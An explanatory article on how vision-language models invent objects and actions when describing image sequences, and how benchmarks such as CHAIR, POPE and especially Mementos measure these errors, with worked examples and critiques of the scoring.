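# Invented objects and actions in AI descriptions of image sequences, and the benchmarks that measure them

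## What counts as hallucination when a model describes a series of images

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video frames as input alongside text. People use these models to caption videos, report what a robot did from its camera recording, and retell wordless comic strips. The descriptions are fluent but often partly wrong. They may name an object that appears in none of the pictures or recount an action that nobody performed, and researchers call these errors hallucinations.

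Early research dealt mostly with single photographs. An image sequence is an ordered set of images showing one episode, such as frames from a video or the panels of a comic, and it allows more kinds of error because it shows events. A model can identify every object correctly and still invent an event, put real events in the wrong order, or attribute one person's action to someone else. Research groups have published many benchmarks (fixed test sets with a fixed way of scoring) that try to count these mistakes, but the counts are hard to compare without knowing what each group defined as a mistake. That definition depends on what the model receives, which is much less than the full video.

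### How a model reads frames

*Mosaic* (2026) describes the three parts that today's models typically have: a vision encoder that turns pictures into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those numbers into a format the language model can use, and the language model itself.

Software first picks some frames out of a video clip. The default for Google's Gemini models is one frame per second, according to their developer documentation. The encoder then cuts each frame into small square patches and produces a visual token for each patch. A token is the unit that a language model handles; in text, it is a word or a piece of one. A frame of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, yields 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, the standard case in *Dual-Signal Adaptive KV-Cache Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Because the tokens add up quickly, developers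 reduce their number. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that combines each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. The earlier Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames inside its encoder, according to *TimeLens* (2025). Gemini uses 66 tokens for a frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the whole route from frames to language model in one line:

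$$z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:T}))$$

Here $x_{1:T}$ are the $T$ frames, $E_v$ is the encoder, $P$ is the projector, and $z_{1:L}$ are the $L$ tokens that reach the language model. The language model gets the order of the frames from the positions of their tokens, and sometimes also from labels. *Penguin-VL* (2026), for example, puts a written timestamp before each video frame but separates the images in an ordinary sequence with only a line break. The language model therefore mostly has to infer motion from the differences between stills.

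The language model then writes. It picks one token, adds it to the text so far, picks the next, and carries on until the description ends. The probability of a description of $N$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, given a video $V$, is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid V)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid V,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on both the video and the words generated so far, and the formula doesn't specify how much weight each gets. If the text so far is "a man on a tennis court is", "playing" is a likely next word almost regardless of what the man is doing. Such an expectation, learned in training, is called a prior.

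Later processing cannot recover what happens between two sampled frames. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) points out that a model limited to 64 frames gets roughly one frame every five seconds from a five-minute video. A person can pick up a cup and put it down again in that time. Google warns that sampling at one frame per second may lose detail in fast action. Wu and colleagues list brief events, small objects and long-range relations among the things that compression can erase. As a partial way around fixed sampling, Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe a mode in which the model searches the video itself, loads the stretches it needs and raises the frame rate where something moves quickly, though the fixed rate remains Google's default.

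Missing frames are a good explanation for a model's omissions, but they do not by themselves explain why it invents things. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) studies descriptions that get the setting right and the central action wrong, and attributes these errors to two biases that models acquire in training. Scenery and prominent objects stay in view from frame to frame, so a model learns to match words to them more easily than to a short or subtle movement. Training on detailed captions also strengthens the model's association between a setting and its usual actions, and the model then fluently describes an action for which it has little visual evidence.

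### Two men or three: a worked case

*Mementos* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of image sequences, separates two kinds of hallucination. An object hallucination names an object that is not in the images, or misidentifies one that is. A behavioural hallucination describes an action or event that the images do not show; many other papers call this "action hallucination" or "event hallucination". Leaving out an object or event that the images show is an omission, which needs to be counted separately.

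One of their examples has all three. They gave GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, a sequence of four images from everyday life. GPT-4V described two men in a mock fight on outdoor stairs. In its description, one man holds a long, flexible object, perhaps a strip of metal or rubber, and threatens to strike the other, who is climbing the stairs with a similar object. The first man swings. The climber, now halfway through a doorway, turns around grinning, and the confrontation ends amicably.

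The human annotators described three men. A man in brown climbs the stairs slowly, holding the railings with both hands, and talks with a man in black, who watches him attentively and also holds the railing. The man in brown turns back to continue the conversation. A third man looks on from the door. This is a reference description, one that people have written or checked and that is used as the standard for scoring.

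Wang and colleagues highlight the errors without sorting them by type. One way to sort them:

| GPT-4V's description | Reference description | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both men hold a long, flexible object | Both men hold the railings | Object hallucination |
| One man threatens the other, then tries to hit him | The two men talk | Behavioural hallucination |
| The mock confrontation ends amicably | There is no confrontation | Behavioural hallucination |
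| Two men are present | A third man watches from the door | Omission |
| No railings and no conversation | The men hold the railings and talk | Omission |

The description is right that a man climbs outdoor stairs and turns back. Its errors look connected. The long objects may well be misread handrails, and once each man is described as holding a stick, a fight follows naturally. The climber "halfway through the doorway" may be the third man, merged with the man in brown. Both explanations are guesses based on the two texts.

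The grin is harder to classify because the annotators neither mention it nor say that the man kept a straight face. A detail missing from the reference may still be in the pictures, and any score that relies on a reference has this problem.

Scores of this kind usually come down to three quantities. Precision is the share of the model's items that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's items that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

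$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4V's staircase description is reduced to six behaviours (climb, turn back, threaten, attack, hit, smile) and the reference to five (climb, turn back, hold the railing, talk, watch). Two items match, so precision is 2/6, or 0.33, recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and F1 is about 0.36. Invented items lower precision and omitted items lower recall. But if a list of objects includes "man" only once, the third man does not lower the score, because "man" still matches "man".

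A model can achieve high precision by writing only "some people are outdoors," which will rarely be wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore report recall of actions alongside their hallucination rate.

### Counting invented objects in single images

The habit of scoring descriptions against a list of what is really there goes back to a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has a version that counts objects and a version that counts captions:

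$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

The first formula is one minus object precision. The captions in that study were single sentences, so the second formula gives the share of captions with at least one invented object.

In the paper's opening example, a captioning system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image contained no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is false, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and the caption counts as hallucinated, so CHAIR_s is 1.00. Another system left out the bench and made no errors. The case for a separate measure was that CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human-written ones, gave the false caption 0.87 and the true one 0.54.

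Rohrbach and colleagues automated the counting by restricting it to the 80 object types labelled in MSCOCO, a widely used collection of photographs, and mapping synonyms onto them ("player" becomes "person"). An object counted as present if either the image labels or the human captions included it. On the standard test split, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from 2018 systems contained an invented object. The researchers chose not to count omissions, because a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything in the scene.

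CHAIR scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt when language models write the captions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) compared two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". The share of mPLUG-Owl's captions with an invented object was 25.4% with the first prompt and 76.8% with the second. The second prompt produced captions almost three times as long, and longer captions have more room for errors.

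Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), does away with the caption and asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects for the other half come from one of three procedures:

- random: any object that is not in the image;
- popular: the objects most frequent in the whole collection that this image lacks;
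- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with what the image does contain, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop.

The adversarial questions test for co-occurrence, the tendency of certain things to appear together in training data. But the models of 2023 often failed even on the random questions. LLaVA, an early open model, answered yes to 95% of them and was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Its F1 was 68.65%, only about two points above the 66.7% that a model would get by always answering yes, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

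The CHAIR and POPE scores above describe systems long since replaced, but both measures are still used. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE. Both are limited for a series of images because they check only whether objects exist, so they would miss the staircase fight as long as the stick had the right name.

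### Adding actions

Ullah and Mohanta (2022), in *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning*, made what they believed was the first attempt to deal with the problem in video, and split it into object and action hallucination. Their measure, COAHA, adds a penalty for each:

$$\text{COAHA} = \frac{\sum_{h \in H_O} d_h}{T} + \frac{\sum_{a \in H_A} d_a}{T}$$

$H_O$ and $H_A$ are the hallucinated objects and actions, and $T$ is the average length of the human captions. Each $d$ is supposed to be the average distance in meaning between the invented item and the real ones, so that a near-synonym is penalized less than a wild invention. The idea is sensible, but the written formula for $d$ mistakenly uses cosine similarity, which is higher for words that are closer in meaning. Taken literally, it would penalize the near-synonym more. Anyone reusing COAHA would have to check whether the code computes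 distance or similarity.

In *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) took 300 videos and collected captions from five systems on each of two datasets. Three graduate students marked every sentence and word that contradicted the video or described something not in it, and found errors in 57.0% of the sentences. On videos of varied human activities, 38.3% of the errors were wrong actions, 25.6% were mistakes about people (such as gender or age), and 19.6% were wrong objects. On cooking videos, objects accounted for 92.7% of the errors. Whether models invent more objects or more actions therefore depends on the footage.

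Those captioning systems predate today's vision-language models, so the percentages are little guide to current ones. The finding about measurement remains more relevant. Liu and Wan compared the usual automatic scores with the students' judgments and found weak correlations, such as 0.15 for CIDEr at the paragraph level on the activity videos. Their own measure, FactVC, correlated better. They built it by further training CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, on correct captions and deliberately corrupted ones. The students were told to ignore whatever a caption left out, so the hand count measures only precision. Some later work also measures coverage. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) reports hallucination, coverage and F1 separately for objects and for actions.

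### Distorting what is visible, fabricating what is not

Sorting errors into objects and actions doesn't separate claims that the images contradict from claims that they can't confirm. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction for object hallucinations in captions, calling them "intrinsic" if the image shows they are false and "extrinsic" if nobody can verify them from the image. The climber's grin is extrinsic for a reader who has only the reference description, though the pictures might show whether the climber is grinning.

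*Distorted or Fabricated* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), a survey of video hallucination, instead classifies errors by whether the video contains visual evidence for what the model is describing. If it does, but the model gets the relations wrong, the error is called dynamic distortion. This covers events in the wrong order, wrong durations, miscounted repetitions, and people or scenes that the model merges. If the video contains no such evidence, the error is called content fabrication. The model may have added an action because a familiar object or setting suggested it, or because of the soundtrack, as when music leads it to report dancing.

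Their example is the output "The person is standing up." If the video shows the person sitting down, the model has reversed the direction of a real movement, and the error is distortion. If the video shows no such movement, the error is fabrication. The same sentence can be either, so classifying the error requires checking the video. In the staircase example, the attempted blow is fabrication. If GPT-4V merged the man at the door with the man in brown, that would be distortion. The missing conversation is neither, because the scheme covers only statements in the output.

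Huang and colleagues present the two categories as mutually exclusive, and the rule seems workable for continuous video. It is harder to apply to sampled frames. Suppose one image shows a woman in a chair and the next shows her standing beside it. A human viewer would write "She stood up," which is almost certainly true, but under a strict reading of the rule the statement is unsupported because no image shows her rising. Whoever writes the reference descriptions has to decide whether to describe only what the frames contain or also what must have happened between them.

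## How Mementos builds its image sequences and scores descriptions

Mementos has 4,761 image sequences, each with one reference description, so its makers had to settle that question thousands of times. Their aim was to describe the images, not the videos behind them. Wang and colleagues took the images from three kinds of material, or domains:

| Domain | Source | Sampling | Training | Validation | Total |
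| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily life | Home videos | First frame, then one in every 100 | 3,055 | 450 | 3,505 |
| Robotics | Recordings of robot arms | About 20 images per recording, or every fifth frame if it is short | 902 | 199 | 1,101 |
| Comics | Wordless comics and storyboards | Screenshots of the panels | 105 | 50 | 155 |
| All | | | 4,062 | 699 | 4,761 |

The benchmark's scores come only from the 699 validation sequences. The rest are for training models.

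### Choosing the images

The daily-life videos come from *NExT-QA* (Xiao, Shang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions about everyday footage such as family gatherings, children playing and pets. Wang and colleagues took videos of 400 to 2,500 frames and kept the first frame and every hundredth frame after it, which gives roughly 4 to 25 images per video. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for home video, the images are 3.3 seconds apart. Gemini's current default of one frame per second would give more than three times as many.

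The robot recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of video datasets from many university laboratories. Wang and colleagues chose parts of it with varied tasks and a resolution above 128 by 128 pixels. If a recording has more than 100 frames, they divide its length by 20 and take one frame per interval, so it yields about 20 images however long it is. From recordings of 20 to 100 frames they take every fifth frame. A longer home video therefore gives more images, while a longer robot recording gives images that are further apart. Two of the 19 sub-collections supply 700 of the recordings, so the domain is less varied than its list of sources suggests. (The paper's breakdown by sub-collection adds up to 1,176 recordings, not 1,101.)

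The comics have no words, come from websites, and include 20 film storyboards in comic style. An artist chose each panel, usually to show a change in the story, while a frame taken at a fixed interval may show nothing important.

About two thirds of the validation sequences have between 4 and 14 images, and 32% have more than 15. Wang and colleagues also count the behaviours in each reference description and call this number the episode length. Robotics episodes mostly have one to three behaviours, as in "pick up and place", while the others range from 4 to 17. Scores for individual robotics sequences are therefore coarse. If the reference has two actions, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

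### Writing the reference descriptions

Human annotators wrote the robotics and comics reference descriptions from scratch, and the researchers then checked them. For the daily-life ones, the annotators started from drafts by GPT-4V, one of the nine models the paper tests.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4V the sampled images along with the question-answer pairs from NExT-QA, and told it to combine everything into one paragraph. Over a year, 100 undergraduates had written and answered the NExT-QA questions, and the dataset's training videos have nearly ten pairs each. For a video of a toddler falling off a stone, the pairs include why the toddler was crying ("Fell backwards") and how a woman reacted ("Ran to pick toddler up"). Because the students had worked from whole videos, the researchers told GPT-4V that some objects and actions in the answers might not be in the images, and to leave those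 out. Annotators then corrected GPT-4V's drafts, deleted events that the images did not show and added missing details. A separate group of annotators reviewed the result.

If the annotators did this consistently, no model loses marks for missing an event that fell between two frames. The staircase reference suggests they were not very strict. It describes a man climbing "slowly" and talking with another man, but still images can't directly show speed or speech. Those details may be reasonable inferences from the pictures or left over from answers about the full video.

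The source material also affects what the references leave out. Xiao and colleagues wanted to test whether models understand why and in what order things happen, so 48% of their questions concern causes and 29% concern timing. Only 23% ask for plain description, such as where the scene takes place or how many children are in it. The answers average 2.6 words. A paragraph built from them will cover the main events well and background objects poorly. This fits Wang and colleagues' definition of the references as accounts of the primary objects and their behaviours, but it becomes a problem when the scoring treats the reference as a complete list of what the images show.

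### From a paragraph to six numbers

The scoring has five steps.

1. The model under test receives the images and a request for a one-paragraph description of what is happening. Some models get the images one after another, which Wang and colleagues call sequential input. For models that take only one image, they paste the whole sequence into a single composite picture, which they call combined input.
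2. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, receives the reference description and the model's description together, without the images. It returns four lists: the objects and the actions in each text. Objects must be tangible and no more than two words long. Actions must relate to the listed objects and appear in root form ("bark", not "barking"). GPT-4 also has to replace synonyms across the lists with a single word.
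3. A synonym graph catches equivalent words that remain. It is a set of one-way links from words that models use to words in the references, such as from "lift up" to "pick up". If a model's keyword has a link, the reference's word replaces it.
4. The keywords in the model's lists either match a keyword in the reference's lists or do not. Precision, recall and F1 follow from the number of matches, separately for objects and for behaviours.
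5. The results for single sequences are averaged into six numbers per model.

For a single pair of lists, F1 is twice the number of shared keywords divided by the lists' combined length.

Wang and colleagues made the synonym graphs by hand. They used GPT-4 to extract keywords from all the validation references and from descriptions by GPT-4V, LLaVA and Gemini, then linked each model's words to the reference words they considered equivalent. Each domain has separate graphs for objects and behaviours, all public.

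The average of the F1 scores in step 5 differs from the F1 of the average precision and recall, so readers can't recompute the published F1 column from the other two. The overall figures on Wang and colleagues' leaderboard also weight every sequence equally, so daily life makes up 64% of the result and comics only 7%. The leaderboard then ranks models by the plain mean of all six numbers.

### A dog, a toy and a score

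The instructions for GPT-4 include one example with its correct lists. In the reference description, a dog in a house is wary of a moving metal toy. The dog keeps its distance, barks, leans back, stops when the toy stops, and finally looks up. The model describes a collage in which two dogs play with a toy alligator and sometimes stand on it.

| | Reference | Model | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
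| Objects | dog, toy, house | dog, toy | dog, toy |
| Actions | interaction, bark, express intimidation, move, lean backward, stop, look up | play, stand, interaction | interaction |

The model lists two objects, and both match objects in the reference, which has three. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. The model also lists three actions, but only one matches an action in the reference, which has seven. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/7, and F1 is 2/10, or 0.2.

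The low action score is fair, because the model described one frightened dog as two playful ones. The perfect object precision is harder to defend, because the reference has one dog and no alligator. Precision is perfect because "two dogs" is reduced to "dog" and "toy alligator" to "toy". The word "collage" suggests that the model received combined input and counted the same dog twice, a serious error that doesn't lower object precision.

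The only matching action is "interaction", which would fit almost any description of a dog near a toy. Without that word, the action F1 would be zero. The lists also don't record who did what. In the reference, the toy moves and the dog barks, but the action list includes "move" and "bark" without their subjects.

Wang and colleagues treat precision as the measure of hallucination and recall as the measure of how much of the episode the model got right. Later papers have not always kept the two apart or used the same metrics, so results on Mementos can mean quite different things. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (2024) measures object and behavioural hallucination with the two F1 scores, although F1 also falls when a model leaves something out. *Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal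 Models* (2024) averages the object and behaviour F1 into one number, which would give the dog description 0.5 and hide the contrast between its two parts. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (You, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses Mementos sequences but replaces F1 with BEACH, a behavioural counterpart of CHAIR. One version of BEACH is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated behaviour, and the other divides the number of hallucinated behaviours by the number of annotated ones.

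### Checking GPT-4's keyword lists

To find out whether GPT-4 extracts keywords reliably, Wang and colleagues picked 200 validation sequences at random, had people extract the keywords from both descriptions, and recalculated the scores for four models. These are the F1 results, in percent:

| Model | Objects, GPT-4's lists | Objects, human lists | Behaviours, GPT-4's lists | Behaviours, human lists |
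| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 54.13 | 52.01 | 34.12 | 32.67 |
| Gemini | 36.88 | 37.09 | 24.02 | 22.99 |
| Chat-UniVi | 39.52 | 36.46 | 27.15 | 26.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.09 | 39.77 | 28.59 | 29.18 |

Across all six measures, most of the differences are at least 1 percentage point, and the largest is 3.45. GPT-4's lists gave the higher score in 18 of the 24 comparisons, so the automatic procedure tends to score models slightly too high. On four of the six measures, the order of the models is the same with either kind of list. On object recall, Gemini and LLaVA-1.5 swap third and fourth place. On object F1, the three models behind GPT-4V are so close that a small change in the lists reorders them, and Chat-UniVi, an open model designed for images and video, drops from second place to fourth. A gap of less than about three points between two models is probably too small to rely on.

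This is decent evidence that GPT-4 can extract nouns and verbs from a paragraph about as well as a person can. But the comparison uses averages, so mistakes on single sequences can cancel out. More importantly, the human extractors worked from the same two texts as GPT-4. If the model being tested wrote "smile" and the reference has no smile, both methods count the word against the model. Nobody in this comparison checked the images to see whether the man was smiling, so it doesn't show how many unmatched keywords are false.

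### Where a match and the truth come apart

Some keywords that don't match the reference are almost certainly correct. In one sequence, a robot arm opens a drawer. In the reference description, the arm locates the drawer and pulls it open. In GPT-4V's description, it extends towards the drawer, grasps the handle, pulls the drawer open and reveals the contents. Suppose GPT-4 lists these actions as "extend", "grasp", "pull open" and "reveal". Only "pull open" matches, so precision is 25%. Wang and colleagues consider "grasp" a real error, because the arm took hold of the drawer's side and not its handle. But the arm had to reach the drawer before opening it, and "extend" lowers the score as much as "grasp" does.

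This matters more when a model writes longer descriptions. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4V described a photograph accurately and in more detail than any of five human-written captions. Every measure that compared its text with those captions scored it too low. Mementos has only one reference per sequence, so a given true detail is even less likely to appear there.

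Errors also go the other way, as the second dog shows. A precision score may therefore overstate or understate a model's hallucinations, so it isn't a safe upper or lower limit on the real rate.

The order of events does not affect the score, even though Mementos is a benchmark about image sequences. In one of the comics, a bear tries to pull a carrot out of a hole, fails and sighs, and then a rabbit pulls out a carrot and gives it to the bear. A description that swapped the two animals would get the same score, because it would contain the same objects and verbs. A description that recounted the events backwards would also get the same score. Question-based tests are better suited to catching such mistakes, because they can include a question about which event came first.

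The synonym graph creates a different kind of unfairness. Its links cover the vocabulary of GPT-4V, LLaVA and Gemini, but the paper tests six other models as well, and researchers have since run newer ones through the same script. If a model uses a correct word that the graph lacks, the script counts that word as an invented action and the reference's unmatched word as an omission. GPT-4 should catch some of these cases when it merges synonyms in step 2. Still, the three models behind the graph took the top three places on the January 2024 leaderboard, and the graph makes it harder to know whether they were simply the best of the nine.

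### GPT-4V and its own drafts

GPT-4V may have a more direct advantage because it drafted the daily-life references, which make up nearly two thirds of the validation set. Its phrasing and choice of details may have survived the corrections. Research on language models gives some idea of how much this could matter, though all of it concerns text rather than images.

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with those on tests written by people. Models generally did better on their own tests, mainly because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it made when writing the answer key. These mistakes accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while wording style accounted for 15% and 9%. If the same holds for image descriptions, human correction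 of GPT-4V's drafts should have removed most of its advantage. The rest would come from wording and emphasis, which an annotator looking for factual mistakes has little reason to change.

Bias may be worse when the same model both writes a test and grades it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation tests in which one model wrote the source texts and graded the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each ranked its own translations first on average. The bias was smaller when a separate automatic measure did the grading. Mementos has a mild form of this arrangement, since GPT-4V drafts the references and GPT-4 extracts the keywords. Extracting keywords leaves much less room for favouritism than grading, and the check on 200 sequences found only small differences from human extraction, so the drafts are the greater concern.

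The Mementos results do not show whether GPT-4V benefited from the drafts. Its lead over the next-best model in behaviour F1 was largest in daily life, as expected if the drafts helped. But its lead in object F1 was largest in robotics, where people wrote every reference. The domains also differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. A better test would be to have people write new references for some of the daily-life sequences without seeing the drafts, then score all the models again.

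### Scoring by meaning

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a description can mean the same as the reference and still score badly because its words are missing from the synonym graph. They call for future scoring methods based more on semantic understanding and less on matching keywords. Such methods would help with synonyms, and could help with the order of events and who did what. They would not by themselves help with true details that the reference leaves out, because checking those details requires looking at the images again. Some later benchmarks instead check a description sentence by sentence.

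The easiest way to score by meaning is to have a vision-language model judge the descriptions, but this brings back the problem of favouritism. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Each model then graded all 54,000 captions, once with human-written references and once without. A model may give its own captions high grades because they are good, so Koyama and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each writer's captions did with all the judges. After these adjustments, all 12 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and small open models, still favoured their own captions, even when they had the human references. Some also favoured captions by other models from the same family. Combining the grades of several judges reduced the bias without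 making the grading worse, so a benchmark that moves from keywords to meaning would benefit from using more than one judge.

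## What nine models got wrong on Mementos

Wang and colleagues published their scores in January 2024. Two of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and the first version of Google's Gemini, were commercial. The other seven were open, and only two of those, Video-LLaMA-2 and Chat-UniVi, could take a series of images. Newer systems have since replaced all nine, so the scores show how models performed in early 2024.

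The table gives the results, in percent, for four of the models. LLaVA-1.5 received combined input (all the images pasted into one picture), and the other three received sequential input.

| Domain | Model | Object precision | Object recall | Object F1 | Behaviour precision | Behaviour recall | Behaviour F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily life | GPT-4V | 51.0 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 33.0 | 36.7 | 33.6 |
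| | Gemini | 42.1 | 35.9 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 21.6 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 47.0 | 37.7 | 40.2 | 37.3 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| | Chat-UniVi | 40.8 | 40.7 | 39.1 | 31.1 | 22.3 | 24.9 |
| Robotics | GPT-4V | 65.4 | 63.9 | 63.0 | 24.4 | 60.7 | 34.0 |
| | Gemini | 46.3 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 46.6 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| | Chat-UniVi | 32.6 | 35.4 | 32.4 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
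| Comics | GPT-4V | 37.6 | 49.5 | 41.7 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 18.1 |
| | Gemini | 40.6 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 35.6 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| | Chat-UniVi | 31.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 12.0 |

### Actions score lower than objects

Over the whole benchmark, every model had a lower F1 for behaviours than for objects. In the daily-life domain, GPT-4V scored 53.5% for objects and 33.6% for behaviours. The only exceptions within a single domain were in robotics, where Video-LLaMA-2 and InstructBLIP named objects so badly that their behaviour scores were as high or higher.

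Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were much better at recognizing objects than at working out what happened. That is probably true, but the scores exaggerate the difference because two people describing the same pictures would disagree more about verbs than about nouns. Most people would call a spoon a spoon, but they could describe one arm movement as "reach", "extend" or "approach". The size of the exaggeration is unknown because Wang and colleagues do not report how a second human description would have scored.

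GPT-4V's lead in behaviours came from recall. Across all domains, it found 42.4% of the reference behaviours, against 26.3% for Gemini and 22.1% for LLaVA-1.5. Its precision, the share of the behaviours it described that matched the reference, was 29.4%, about the same as Gemini's 31.0% and LLaVA-1.5's 29.2%. Wang and colleagues use precision to measure hallucination, and by that measure the best model on their leaderboard was no better than the next two at avoiding invented actions.

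Seven of the nine models did worst at describing behaviours in comics, while MiniGPT4 and MiniGPT5 did even worse with robots. GPT-4V's behaviour F1 was 18.1% on comics and about 34% in the other two domains. For the comic about the bear who can't pull up a carrot, GPT-4V described a bear gleefully eating a large red apple and then gazing sadly at the core. In its description, three rabbits then pop up among the carrots, and one pats the bear's back while it eats a carrot. The reference has no apple, but it does mention the bear's red trousers, which GPT-4V may have mistaken for one. GPT-4V also left out the failed attempt to pull up the carrot, on which the story depends.

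Comics leave the reader to infer what happens between panels, and their drawing styles vary widely. Wang and colleagues suspect that the open models had also seen little training data like the comics or the robot footage. The validation set has only 50 comics, so small differences between models' scores on them mean little.

### Pasting the images together

Three models took both kinds of input, so their results show what pasting the images together costs. These are the F1 scores over all domains, from Wang and colleagues' leaderboard:

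| Model | Objects, sequential | Objects, combined | Behaviours, sequential | Behaviours, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 55.4 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini | 38.9 | 34.4 | 26.2 | 23.3 |
| Chat-UniVi | 37.1 | 29.9 | 23.7 | 19.5 |

With combined input, GPT-4V's object score fell by 21 points and Gemini's by fewer than 5. Gemini started from a lower score, though, and the two models ended up almost equal. GPT-4V's steepest fall was in robotics, where its object F1 dropped from 63.0% to 28.6%.

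Wang and colleagues did not test why this happens, but lost detail is a likely reason. Robot recordings of more than 100 frames give about 20 images each. If an encoder cuts every picture into 576 patches, a composite of 20 images has about 29 for each, too few to show a gripper closing on a small object. A model may also mistake the composite for a single scene, as in the description that turned one dog into two. Gemini's object score for comics was slightly higher with combined input (41.2% against 38.5%), perhaps because comic panels are drawn to share a page, but the difference is too small to rely on.

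The input format also affects the ranking. LLaVA-1.5 could only take the images combined into one composite, and GPT-4V's large lead over it disappears when both models are given composites. With combined input, LLaVA-1.5 had the best object F1 of all the models, 39.3%, and tied with GPT-4V and Gemini on behaviours at about 23%. Much of GPT-4V's advantage in the January 2024 ranking therefore depended on taking the images separately. The two models built for video could also do this, but Video-LLaMA-2 scored no higher than LLaVA-1.5 on any of the six overall measures.

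### Why GPT-4V's precision was so low with robots

In robotics, GPT-4V found 60.7% of the reference actions, its best behaviour recall in any domain, but only 24.4% of the actions it listed matched the reference. Counting the other three quarters as hallucinations would almost certainly overstate how many actions it invented.

The robotics references are short, and many have exactly two actions. With two reference actions, a recall of 60.7% means about 1.2 matches per recording. For precision to be 24.4%, GPT-4V must then have listed about five actions:

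$$\frac{2 \times 0.607}{0.244} \approx 5$$

This is a rough estimate, because the published scores are averages over many recordings. But if the reference lists two actions, a description that lists five can't have a precision above 40%, even if all five happened.

GPT-4V's description of the drawer recording includes "extend", which is correct but has no match in the reference, and "grasp", which is wrong. It ends with a filler sentence about the arm's range of motion and its ability to interact with objects. If GPT-4 extracted "interact" as an action, that would lower precision too. In the reference, the arm "has located" the drawer, which no picture can show. A model that sensibly left this out would lose recall.

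Other errors are plainly inventions. In a recording of a robot arm moving a pot from the right side of a stove to the left, one model described the arm as cooking and omitted the move.

Gemini's robotics scores suggest that description length matters a lot. By the same estimate, it listed between two and three actions per recording. Its precision was 38.1%, and although its recall was lower than GPT-4V's, its F1 was higher (39.4% against 34.0%). This may be because it invented less or just because it wrote less. Extra detail is a weaker explanation for LLaVA-1.5's low precision (14.8%), because it also missed three quarters of the reference actions.

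Most likely, GPT-4V usually got the main action right and added true details, filler and some invented content. Only checking its descriptions against the images could show how much there was of each.

### Scores since 2024

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published Mementos scores. In September 2025, all twelve entries on Wang and colleagues' leaderboard still dated from January 20, 2024. The later scores come from papers that use Mementos to test ways of reducing hallucinations in older or smaller open models.

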